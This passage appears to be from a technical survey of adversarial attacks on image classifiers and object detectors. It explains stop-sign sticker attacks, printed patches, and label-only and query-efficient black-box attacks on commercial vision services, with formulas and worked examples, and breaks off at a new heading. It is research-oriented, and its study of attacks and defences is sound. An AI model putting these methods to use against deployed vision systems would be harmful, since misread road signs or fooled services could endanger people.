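In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that a self-driving car would be protected from adversarial examples because its camera records a road sign at many sizes as the car approaches. They altered photographs of stop signs by up to 51 brightness levels, printed them, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the object detector YOLO on the new photos. A detector draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels it, while a classifier gives one label to the whole image.

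At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance had destroyed the perturbation. But YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance too, so the attack had few detections left to prevent. Attacks also do not always weaken with distance. In another of their tests, a gradient-sign attack on a sign classifier worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, probably because its pattern was coarser.

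Lu and colleagues also drove a car towards altered posters attached to a real stop sign. In one drive, the detector labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They reasoned that a controller could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

The argument depends on the attack failing in most frames. But the perturbations were not designed to work at several distances, so the test could not rule out an attack that was. The paper explicitly leaves open whether anyone could make examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions".

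### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer the same month. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one pattern that works on average over random changes of view:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \Big[ \log P\big(y' \mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda \,\big\| \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\|_2 \Big]$$

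$x$ is the original pattern, $x'$ the altered one and $y'$ the label the attacker wants. Each transformation $t$ turns the pattern into the picture that the classifier receives, for example by rotating and resizing it and dimming the light. $T$ is the range of transformations and how often each occurs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The first term is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in $y'$. The second measures the visible difference in LAB, a colour system in which distances roughly match what people perceive, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

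The attacker can't average over every possible view, so each step uses a new random sample of views. The attacker computes the gradient for each view in the sample, averages the gradients and uses the result to update the pattern.

For example, suppose an object has three colour values and a classifier labels it either "turtle" or "rifle". In each of three views, the score for "rifle" starts at −0.2, which the logistic function converts to a confidence of 0.45. The attacker may change each colour value by 0.1. For simplicity, let $\lambda$ be zero.

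| View | Slopes of the "rifle" score for the three colours | Confidence at the start | After a step for the front view only | After a step for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 3, 1, −1 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Rotated | −1, 3, 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Distant and dim | 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Average log confidence | | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.63 |

An attacker who considers only the front view raises the first two colours and lowers the third. The label changes to "rifle" in that view but stays "turtle" in the others. The second attacker averages the slopes over all three views, gets 1, 1.67 and 0.67, and so raises all three colours. (All views start with the same confidence, so averaging the slopes of the score or of its logarithm gives the same signs.) This changes the front view's score less, but the label becomes "rifle" in all three views.

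Athalye and colleagues applied the method to solid objects by treating the rendering of a 3D model as a transformation. For a given camera position, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of points on the object's texture, so backpropagation can continue through the image to the texture. They used batches of 40 views with any rotation, some variation in distance, and lighting from half to double brightness. They also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printing.

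"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests on a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed in colour with altered surface patterns and each photographed 100 times from different angles. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle", the randomly chosen target, in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso", the target for that object, in 59 photos, gave another wrong label in 31 and was correct in 10. The network classified both objects correctly every time when they didn't have the altered patterns.

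The turtle shows that an attack can survive large changes in angle and light. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3 units. By comparison, a road sign appears ten times as large to a car's camera at 25 feet as it does at 250 feet. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range and that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. They also had full access to the network.

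### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to real road signs. They argued that simulated views can miss physical effects, so they used photographs of signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and added random crops and changes of brightness. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, finds the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

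$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(x_i + T_i(M\delta),\; y'\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\| \;+\; NPS(M\delta)$$

The mask $M$ is one where a sticker may go and zero elsewhere, which keeps the change on the sign. The first term averages the loss for the target label $y'$ over $n$ photographs. For each photograph $x_i$, the function $T_i$ rotates and resizes the sticker to match the sign. The second term limits the size of the change, and the third is the non-printability score from the spectacle attack.

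To choose where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The remaining changes marked the most vulnerable areas. They then ran the attack again, using a mask to limit it to those areas and shaping the mask to look like graffiti or abstract art.

They tested the stickers on two small classifiers they had trained. One had three convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, and recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified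 every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier and target | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American, Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American, Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers | American, Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | German, Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

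These rates weaken the argument for majority voting. If most frames contain the same wrong answer, a vote confirms it.

But Eykholt and colleagues cropped each frame around the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. When they cropped more randomly but kept most of the sign, the average targeted success rates for the art stickers were 70% and 60%. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first because no one crops the image by hand.

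### From classifiers to detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*) ran two detectors on the images and videos from the RP2 tests: YOLO, which predicts boxes and labels together from a grid laid over the image, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes and then labels them. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

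Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a cropped sign is a poor substitute for a detector's input. Cropping tightly and resizing removes most of the variation in distance and angle that a perturbation has to withstand. A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern also shifts inside the box. Detectors can also use the background as evidence. Finally, the images in the RP2 tests had only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker may have needed to change fewer of them.

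These are good reasons to doubt that the RP2 results applied to cars, but they do not show that detectors are safe, because the stickers had been made for other networks. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this, claiming only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector.

Two months later, three of the four did so themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took frames from videos of stop signs and looked for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across them. They printed three patterns and drove past them. Faster R-CNN detected the most heavily altered sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for a real sign nearby. The other two patterns made little difference, with detection rates of 65% for the altered sign and 58% for the real one in one test, and 43% and 48% in the other. Changes confined to part of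 the sign worked only occasionally, even in image files. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that the detector's search for bounding boxes provides some natural protection.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, got better results by adapting RP2 to YOLO v2. This detector divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, so a sign can appear in any of 1,805 boxes. The attack therefore lowers the highest stop-sign probability among all the boxes until it falls below the detection threshold. Eykholt and colleagues also varied the sign's size, position and perspective while computing the pattern, so that it worked in many cells.

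| Change and detector | Frames with the sign missed indoors | Frames with the sign missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster made for YOLO v2, tested on Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Stickers can fool a detector without covering the whole sign. *ShapeShifter*, also from 2018, adapts expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN and goes further by targeting a specific wrong label.

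The original question about moving cars remained partly open. Eykholt and colleagues reported success at distances of up to 30 feet, which a car at 20 miles an hour covers in about a second, and the car might already have detected the sign from further away. Eykholt's team listed moving vehicles as future work, and other researchers later tested sign attacks on production cars.

### Giving up on invisibility

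The signs that fooled detectors carried changes that anyone could see. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made no attempt to keep the change small. They argued that many systems run without a person checking every input, and that someone who did notice a strange sticker might take it for art. They designed a patch that an attacker can place in a scene without altering any object already there. The attacker looks for the patch $p$ that maximises

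$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\, \Big[ \log P\big(y' \mid A(x, p; t, l)\big) \Big]$$

The operator $A$ rotates and resizes the patch $p$ according to $t$, then pastes it over the image $x$ at location $l$. The expression is the average log confidence in the target label $y'$ over random images, transformations and locations. This is expectation over transformation without the penalty for visible differences, averaged over many images as well as many views. The resulting patch does not depend on a particular background, so one person can design it and others can print it.

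In one demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After Brown and colleagues placed a printed patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggested that the patch works because a classifier must choose one label for a scene that contains several objects, and the patch produces a stronger response than any real object. They therefore expected the patch to do less harm to a detector, which can report a toaster and still find the banana, but they did not test this.

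"Adversarial Patch" tested patches meant to make a network classify any image as a toaster. Patches of different sizes were pasted at random places in digital images, with 400 images for each size. Patches designed with access to the target network worked best. Patches designed on four networks also fooled a fifth, though they had to be larger. Both kinds worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. A patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect.

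*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) criticises earlier physical attacks because the attacker had to alter every object of interest and people could see the change. The patch works without altering each object, but people can still see it. Later attackers tried clothing, road surfaces, beams of light and the camera lens.

There was less evidence that patches worked when printed than when pasted digitally into images. Brown and colleagues showed photographs and a video of printed patches but reported no success rate for them. A printed patch fooled a phone app whose network they had not used to design it, but only some of the time, and only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing, which may partly explain the weak result.

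## 2017–2018: attacking with nothing but the label

An attacker who sees only labels cannot estimate slopes the way ZOO does. In the three-input example, raising or lowering any input by 0.0001 leaves the label at "cat", so every estimated slope is zero.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, described the problem in terms of the loss. A loss calculated from scores changes smoothly with the input, but one calculated from labels is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so an attack has no slope to follow. Labels are informative only near the boundary, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) still gives this as the reason the setting is hard.

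### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with an input that already has the wrong label, however different it looks from the original image, and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Most earlier attacks started with the original and looked for a change that fooled the network.

For an untargeted attack, the attacker fills an image with random pixel values and tries again if the network happens to give it the original's label. For a targeted attack, any image that the network assigns to the target class will do. If $d$ is the current distance from the original, each iteration then works as follows:

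1. The attacker draws a random direction and takes a step of length $\delta d$ in it.
2. The attacker pulls the new input back to distance $d$ from the original, which makes the move a sideways step, and sends it to the network. If the label is correct again, the attacker discards the step and draws another direction.
3. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the input towards the original by $\epsilon d$ and sends it again.
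4. If the label is wrong this time too, the attacker keeps the new input. Otherwise the attacker goes back to the old one.

Here $\epsilon$ is the relative length of the inward step, not a limit on the perturbation. For example, in an image with two pixel values, let $(p, q)$ be an input's difference from the original, so the original is (0, 0). The network gives the wrong label whenever $p + 2q$ is greater than 9.95, but the attacker doesn't know this. The current input is (10, 0), at distance 10. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the sideways step is 1 and the inward step is 0.1.

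| Move | New input | Distance | $p + 2q$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight inwards from (10, 0) | (9.9, 0) | 9.9 | 9.90 | correct |
| Sideways, lowering $q$ | (9.950, −0.995) | 10 | 7.96 | correct |
| Sideways, raising $q$ | (9.950, 0.995) | 10 | 11.94 | wrong |
| Inwards after raising $q$ | (9.851, 0.985) | 9.9 | 11.82 | wrong |

The sideways step takes the input to (10, 1), which is 10.05 from the original. Multiplying both values by 10/10.05 brings the distance back to 10. Moving straight inwards from the starting point fails because the input is already next to the boundary, but the upward sideways step makes room for an inward one. That inward step takes the input to (9.851, 0.985), which the attacker keeps, so the next iteration starts from a distance of 9.9.

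Eighty successful iterations would reduce the distance to 4.48. The closest input with the wrong label is 4.45 from the original, so another 1% reduction must fail, and the attacker has to shorten the steps.

Brendel and colleagues adjust both step lengths automatically. Up close, the boundary looks almost flat, so about half of short sideways steps should stay on the side with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to count as flat, and the attack reduces $\delta$; if about half or more do, it increases $\delta$. It also reduces $\epsilon$ when inward steps fail too often and increases it when they nearly always succeed. The attack has converged when $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

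The method needs many more iterations on a real photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random direction in a space that large is almost parallel to the boundary. Typically only about 1/388 of a step's length moves the input away from the boundary, so even a successful sideways step allows only a tiny inward one.

### How close it came to gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks. The first, a version of the gradient-sign method, looks for the smallest step that fools the network. The second, DeepFool, treats the boundary as flat and moves towards its nearest part. The third, Carlini and Wagner's attack, uses gradients to shrink the perturbation and fool the network at the same time. The table gives the mean squared change per pixel value, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure is the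 median over the test images, and a lower figure is better for the attacker.

| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

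On the three ImageNet networks (the last three columns), the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack but larger ones than DeepFool. In targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack on every network tested. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's mean squared change was 74% larger than Carlini and Wagner's.

The Boundary Attack's win over Carlini and Wagner's attack may depend on how the latter was set up. Brendel and colleagues left its settings at their defaults. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 images per dataset, tuning the constant that balances the attack's two aims separately for each image, and Carlini and Wagner's attack won on every dataset. On ResNet-50, its average ℓ2 distance was 1.94, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries. Cheng and colleagues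 acknowledge that part of that gap comes from the limit on queries, but the tuned attack also won on the two smaller datasets, where the Boundary Attack had time to converge.

The Boundary Attack's main disadvantage was the number of queries it needed. To attack ResNet-50, it used about 1.2 million forward passes, each of which is a query, and no backward passes. DeepFool used about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 of each.

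An attacker who accepts a larger perturbation can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photo of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) stopped the Boundary Attack after about 10,000 queries on each of 50 ImageNet photographs. Its typical change per pixel value was then between 5 and 11 of the 255 brightness levels, depending on the network, compared with less than 0.2 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

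Changes this small are of limited use outside the laboratory. The Boundary Attack's best result on ResNet-50 corresponds to a typical change of 0.08 brightness levels. Saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round most of that away, so an attacker who has to upload a file needs a larger perturbation.

### Distilled networks and Clarifai

The Boundary Attack uses no gradient, so hiding the gradient should not stop it. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that Papernot and colleagues had already defeated with a substitute model. Distillation divides the network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The temperature is high during training and 1 afterwards, so the scores being converted become much larger. For example, if dividing by a temperature of 100 gives scores of 2 and 1, lowering the temperature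 to 1 makes them 200 and 100. The probabilities change from 0.73 and 0.27 to almost exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. But the first class still has the highest score, so the label doesn't change.

The gradient-sign method failed on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. Its mean squared change was larger than on the undistilled networks, rising from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 5.6 to 13 millionths on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call these perturbations fairly similar in size, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the root-mean-square change grew by about half. Carlini and Wagner had shown that a white-box attacker can also get around distillation by using the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

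Brendel and colleagues then attacked two models run by Clarifai, an image-recognition company. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned a confidence score for each name it found, but their attack used only the top name. They counted an attack as successful if the service named a different brand or person, or none at all.

They show five altered images for each model but give no success rate. A few perturbations, such as those for the Shell and SAP logos, were about as small as on the ImageNet networks. Most were much larger, with a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01, or about 8 to 25 brightness levels per value, and left slightly visible noise in some images. The attack therefore worked on a commercial service trained on unknown data.

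Others had fooled Clarifai earlier without sending it any trial images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes a transfer attack in which the attackers made adversarial examples on several of their own networks and submitted the finished images. That attack needs no trial queries but is less reliable. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that only 18% of its targeted examples transferred to Clarifai.

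### Counting labels under random noise

Ilyas and colleagues developed a label-only attack at about the same time as the Boundary Attack. They started with an attacker who sees every score and then removed information, which makes it possible to measure how much the scores help the attacker.

With full scores, they estimate the gradient from random patterns that cover the whole image, instead of changing one value at a time as ZOO does:

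$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \Big[ P(y' \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y' \mid x - \sigma u_i) \Big], \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise, and $P(y' \mid x)$ is the network's score for the target label $y'$. If adding a pattern raises this score and subtracting it lowers the score, the pattern points in a useful direction and gets a positive weight. Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 noisy images per estimate, so each estimate is rough, but it is good enough for projected gradient descent.

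When the service returns scores only for its top few labels, the target label is usually missing at first, so the attacker has no score to improve. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class. They alternate between moving it closer to the original image while keeping the target label on the list, and changing it to raise that label's score. The first step resembles the Boundary Attack's step toward the original image.

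An attacker who receives no scores at all can build a substitute for one. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to the image many times and record how often, and how highly, the target label appears:

$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(x + \mu \delta_i)$$

Each $\delta_i$ is random noise between −1 and 1, $\mu$ sets its strength, and $R$ is larger when the target label ranks higher. If the service returns only one label, this amounts to counting the noisy copies that receive the target label. An image well inside the target's region keeps its label under almost any small noise, while an image on the boundary loses it about half the time.

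The three-input classifier shows why the count can replace a confidence score. The table compares the count with the confidence score for the changes tried in the earlier example. The noise changes each input by a random amount of up to 0.1.

| Input | Confidence in "cat" | Noisy copies labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 | 99.7% |
| $x_3$ lowered by 0.1 | 0.60 | 97.2% |
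| $x_1$ lowered by 0.1 | 0.57 | 91.0% |
| $x_2$ raised by 0.1 | 0.55 | 80.6% |

Both columns rank the changes in the same order, although every input in the table has the label "cat". But the noise has to be strong enough to reach the boundary. If it changed each input by at most 0.01, all the copies would be labelled "cat" and the count would be the same for every input. Ilyas and colleagues used noise of at most 0.001 per pixel value, so their attack works only close to the boundary. The attacker gets there by starting from an image of the target class and moving it towards the original.

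All three attacks were tested on Inception-v3 with random target labels and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. In the tests without full scores, the attacks used only the top label.

| What the attacker sees | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

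Without the last score, the attack needed about 54 times as many queries. Much of the increase comes from the counting, because each substitute score takes 50 queries. Each gradient estimate needs 50 such scores, so it takes 2,500 queries. The total is not directly comparable with the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries, because that figure is for untargeted attacks that minimised the ℓ2 distance.

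### What Google Cloud Vision gave away

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels the contents of images. They had no complete list of its thousands of labels. For each image, the service returned a varying number of labels, each with a confidence score. The scores didn't add up to one, but they rose and fell as the image changed, so this was a partial-score attack rather than a label-only one.

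They started from a photo of a dog and produced an image that looks like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The service still gave "snow" a score of 84%. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in their main tests. The first version of their paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), also includes an untargeted attack on a photo of a rifle. It lowered the highest score of any gun-related label, so that swapping "rifle" for "firearm" would not count as a success.

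These are individual demonstrations, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. Liu and colleagues later fooled the same service using only its top label. Their two published examples took 1,500 and 500 queries. One changed the label from "dog like mammal" to "hair", and the other from "flag" to "sky". Both attacks were untargeted, which is easier than forcing a specific wrong label, such as "dog" for an image of skiers.

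### Which defences fail

Brendel and colleagues argued that label-only attacks could withstand three common defences (hidden gradients, randomness in the model and robust training) much better than other attacks. Only the claim about hidden gradients has held up well. A defender can spoil gradients or round off scores without moving the decision boundary, which is all a label-only attacker needs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide that Brendel and Rauber wrote with Carlini, Athalye and others, recommends trying at least one label-only attack on every new defence, because "defenses can do less to accidentally prevent these attacks".

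The same guide, however, lists randomised models as the most common reason that attacks without gradients fail. The Boundary Attack uses a single label to decide whether to keep a step, and it works mostly near the decision boundary, where a little noise can change that label. In the two-pixel example, one false "correct" label would make the attacker discard the useful step to (9.950, 0.995). A false "wrong" label after an inward step does more harm, because the attacker may then keep an input that the network normally classifies correctly.

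Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested the effect of adding random noise to every image before a CIFAR-10 network classified it. With 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 84.6% of images without the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced this to 20.0%, while the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.34% to 90.57%. Weaker noise, at 0.001, reduced it to 61.3%. When the attacker queried each image ten times and took the most common label, using ten times as many queries in total, success against the stronger noise rose to only 32.9%.

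But an attacker can adapt to the noise. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, showed that changing 1 label in 20 at random made the typical perturbation found by HopSkipJump, a successor to the Boundary Attack, more than three times as large. The Boundary Attack did similarly badly. They then adapted HopSkipJump to estimate how noisy the labels are near the boundary and to make more queries where the noise is worse. At the same noise level, the adapted attack found perturbations as small as it did without noise, using about a third more queries than the original HopSkipJump.

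Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the attack on several published defences, including added image noise, random cropping and randomly switching off parts of the network. They found that these defences added almost no robustness, although the attack sometimes needed a million queries. Randomness therefore increases the number of queries a label-only attack needs but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

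Robust training has held up better, because it moves the decision boundary instead of hiding it. Brendel and colleagues did not test robust training, but Byun and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. With 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 36.0% of images, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary network. However, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.13% to 57.9%.

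The number of queries was an obstacle for attackers. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of Clarifai's services. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900 for one image, and the median label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues would cost about $6,500. A service could also notice a customer sending a million nearly identical pictures, and defenders later built detectors for this. Attackers tried to use fewer queries, and *Sign-OPT* (2019) reports cutting the number by a factor of 5 to 10 by learning more from each label.

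## 2018–2021: random search with far fewer queries

Researchers also tried to reduce the number of queries needed by attacks that use confidence scores. By 2018, a targeted attack on an ImageNet photograph took a median of about 11,000 queries, whether the attacker estimated the gradient, as Ilyas and colleagues did, or used a genetic algorithm. Over the next three years, several teams needed fewer queries by using random search, in which the attacker makes a random change to the image and keeps it only if the correct class's score falls relative to the other classes.

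An attacker who estimates a gradient must query the model many times with tiny changes to the image before taking each step. In a random search, the attacker tests one change with each query and keeps it if it helps the attack. Most random changes help little, so the number of queries depends on which changes the attacker tries.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, described an attack called SimBA that fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker first chooses a set of directions in which the image can move. The set must be orthonormal, which means that each direction has length one and is at right angles to all the others. The attacker then repeats these steps until the label changes:

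1. Draw a direction $q$ at random from those not yet used.
2. Add $\epsilon q$ to the image and send it to the network. If the score for the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. If it doesn't fall, subtract $\epsilon q$ instead and query again. Keep this change if the score falls.
4. If neither change lowers the score, leave the image as it was.

The simplest set has one direction for each pixel value. The table shows the attack on the three-input classifier from the first section, with a step of 0.1. The attacker happens to draw $x_3$ first, then $x_1$ and $x_2$.

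| Query | Change tried | Confidence in "cat" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0.62 | – |
| 1 | raise $x_3$ | 0.65 | undo |
| 2 | lower $x_3$ | 0.60 | keep |
| 3 | raise $x_1$ | 0.65 | undo |
| 4 | lower $x_1$ | 0.55 | keep |
| 5 | raise $x_2$ | 0.475 | keep; the label is now "dog" |

The input is now (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), exactly where the gradient-sign step led, although the attacker never saw a weight or a slope.

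Because the directions are at right angles, the perturbation grows slowly. After $T$ accepted steps it is

$$\delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t q_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \pm\epsilon$$

Its squared length is the sum of $\alpha_s \alpha_t \,(q_s \cdot q_t)$ over all pairs of steps. The product $q_s \cdot q_t$ is zero for two different directions and one for a direction with itself, so only $T$ terms remain, each equal to $\epsilon^2$:

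$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = T\epsilon^2, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{T}$$

Guo and colleagues used a step size of 0.2, so 400 accepted steps give an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 × √400 = 4. If all 400 steps had gone in the same direction, the distance would be 80. With half the step size, it takes four times as many steps to reach the same distance.

Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions, single pixel values and wave patterns of different widths. The wave patterns came from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses to break up images. Guo's team started with only the broadest eighth of the waves. In a test on ResNet-50, 98% of these broad waves lowered the correct class's score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixel values.

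They then ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For comparison, they also ran the attack by Ilyas and colleagues and a later one called Bandits, which saves queries by reusing earlier gradient estimates and treating neighbouring pixels alike.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
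| Bandits | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
| SimBA, pixel values | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| SimBA, broad waves | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |

A few difficult images raise SimBA's average query counts. The medians were 944 queries with pixel values and 582 with waves. In targeted attacks, though, waves still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while pixel values worked on every image.

The table exaggerates SimBA's lead. Ilyas and colleagues designed their attack for an ℓ∞ limit, so its larger ℓ2 distance is weak evidence against it. The attack's query count also depends heavily on the set-up. In a later test with different settings and a cap of 10,000 queries, it averaged 1,660 queries on the images where it succeeded.

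Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision with 50 random images, trying to remove each image's three top-ranked labels. They succeeded on about 70% of the images within a limit of 5,000 queries per image, which cost $7.50 at the price they quote. Ilyas and colleagues had shown only single examples on a commercial service, not a success rate. But removing three labels is a fairly easy goal. In the published example, the service labelled the altered photo of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun", at 94% each, but it had already given the original photo 61% for "gun".

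Later researchers looked for better search directions. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes a set of directions derived from the gradients of substitute models, but they did no better than well-chosen cosine waves. SimBA may therefore have already come close to the best that any single fixed set of directions can do.

### Searching the corners of a box

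SimBA takes small steps, but under an ℓ∞ limit an attacker can use the whole allowance from the start. Each pixel value may change by anything from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$, so the permitted perturbations form a box with one dimension per pixel value. At a corner of the box, every value has changed by the full $\epsilon$, up or down.

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, assumed that good perturbations lie at these corners. This is true for a linear classifier, where the gradient-sign step raises the loss the most and ends at a corner. The loss of a real network isn't linear, but when Moon and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on a CIFAR-10 network until the attack stopped improving, most of the perturbation's values ended at one of the two extremes.

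The attacker therefore only has to decide whether each value goes up or down. A 299-by-299 colour image still has $2^{268{,}203}$ corners, far too many to try. To make the search manageable, Moon and colleagues moved whole blocks of pixels together:

1. Lower every value by $\epsilon$, and divide a 256-by-256 noise image into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour channels, this gives 192 blocks. The attacker enlarges the noise image to fit the photograph.
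2. Measure how much the loss would rise if each block were at $+\epsilon$ instead. Raise the best block, then the next best, for as long as the loss keeps rising.
3. Lower any raised block again if doing so now increases the loss.
4. Split each block into four and repeat with the smaller blocks.

Raising one block can change how much raising another increases the loss, so a plain greedy search would measure every block again after each change. Moon and colleagues kept the old measurements in a ranked list and repeated only the one at the top. This shortcut is safe if raising a block always helps less once others are raised. They gave a two-pixel counterexample to this condition, in which raising one pixel adds 0.57 to the loss if it is raised first but 1.43 if it is raised second. The shortcut still worked well in practice, and most attacks succeeded before the blocks became very small.

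On Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the corner search fooled the network on 98.5% of 10,000 images. Bandits fooled it on 94.9% and used about 40% more queries. The corner search also has no step size to tune, while the results of Bandits varied more when Moon and colleagues changed its settings. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the search fooled 48.0% of images, slightly more than the 47.2% for projected gradient descent with full access to the network. The gradient attack ran for only 20 steps, though, so it was not a very strong comparison.

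### Square Attack

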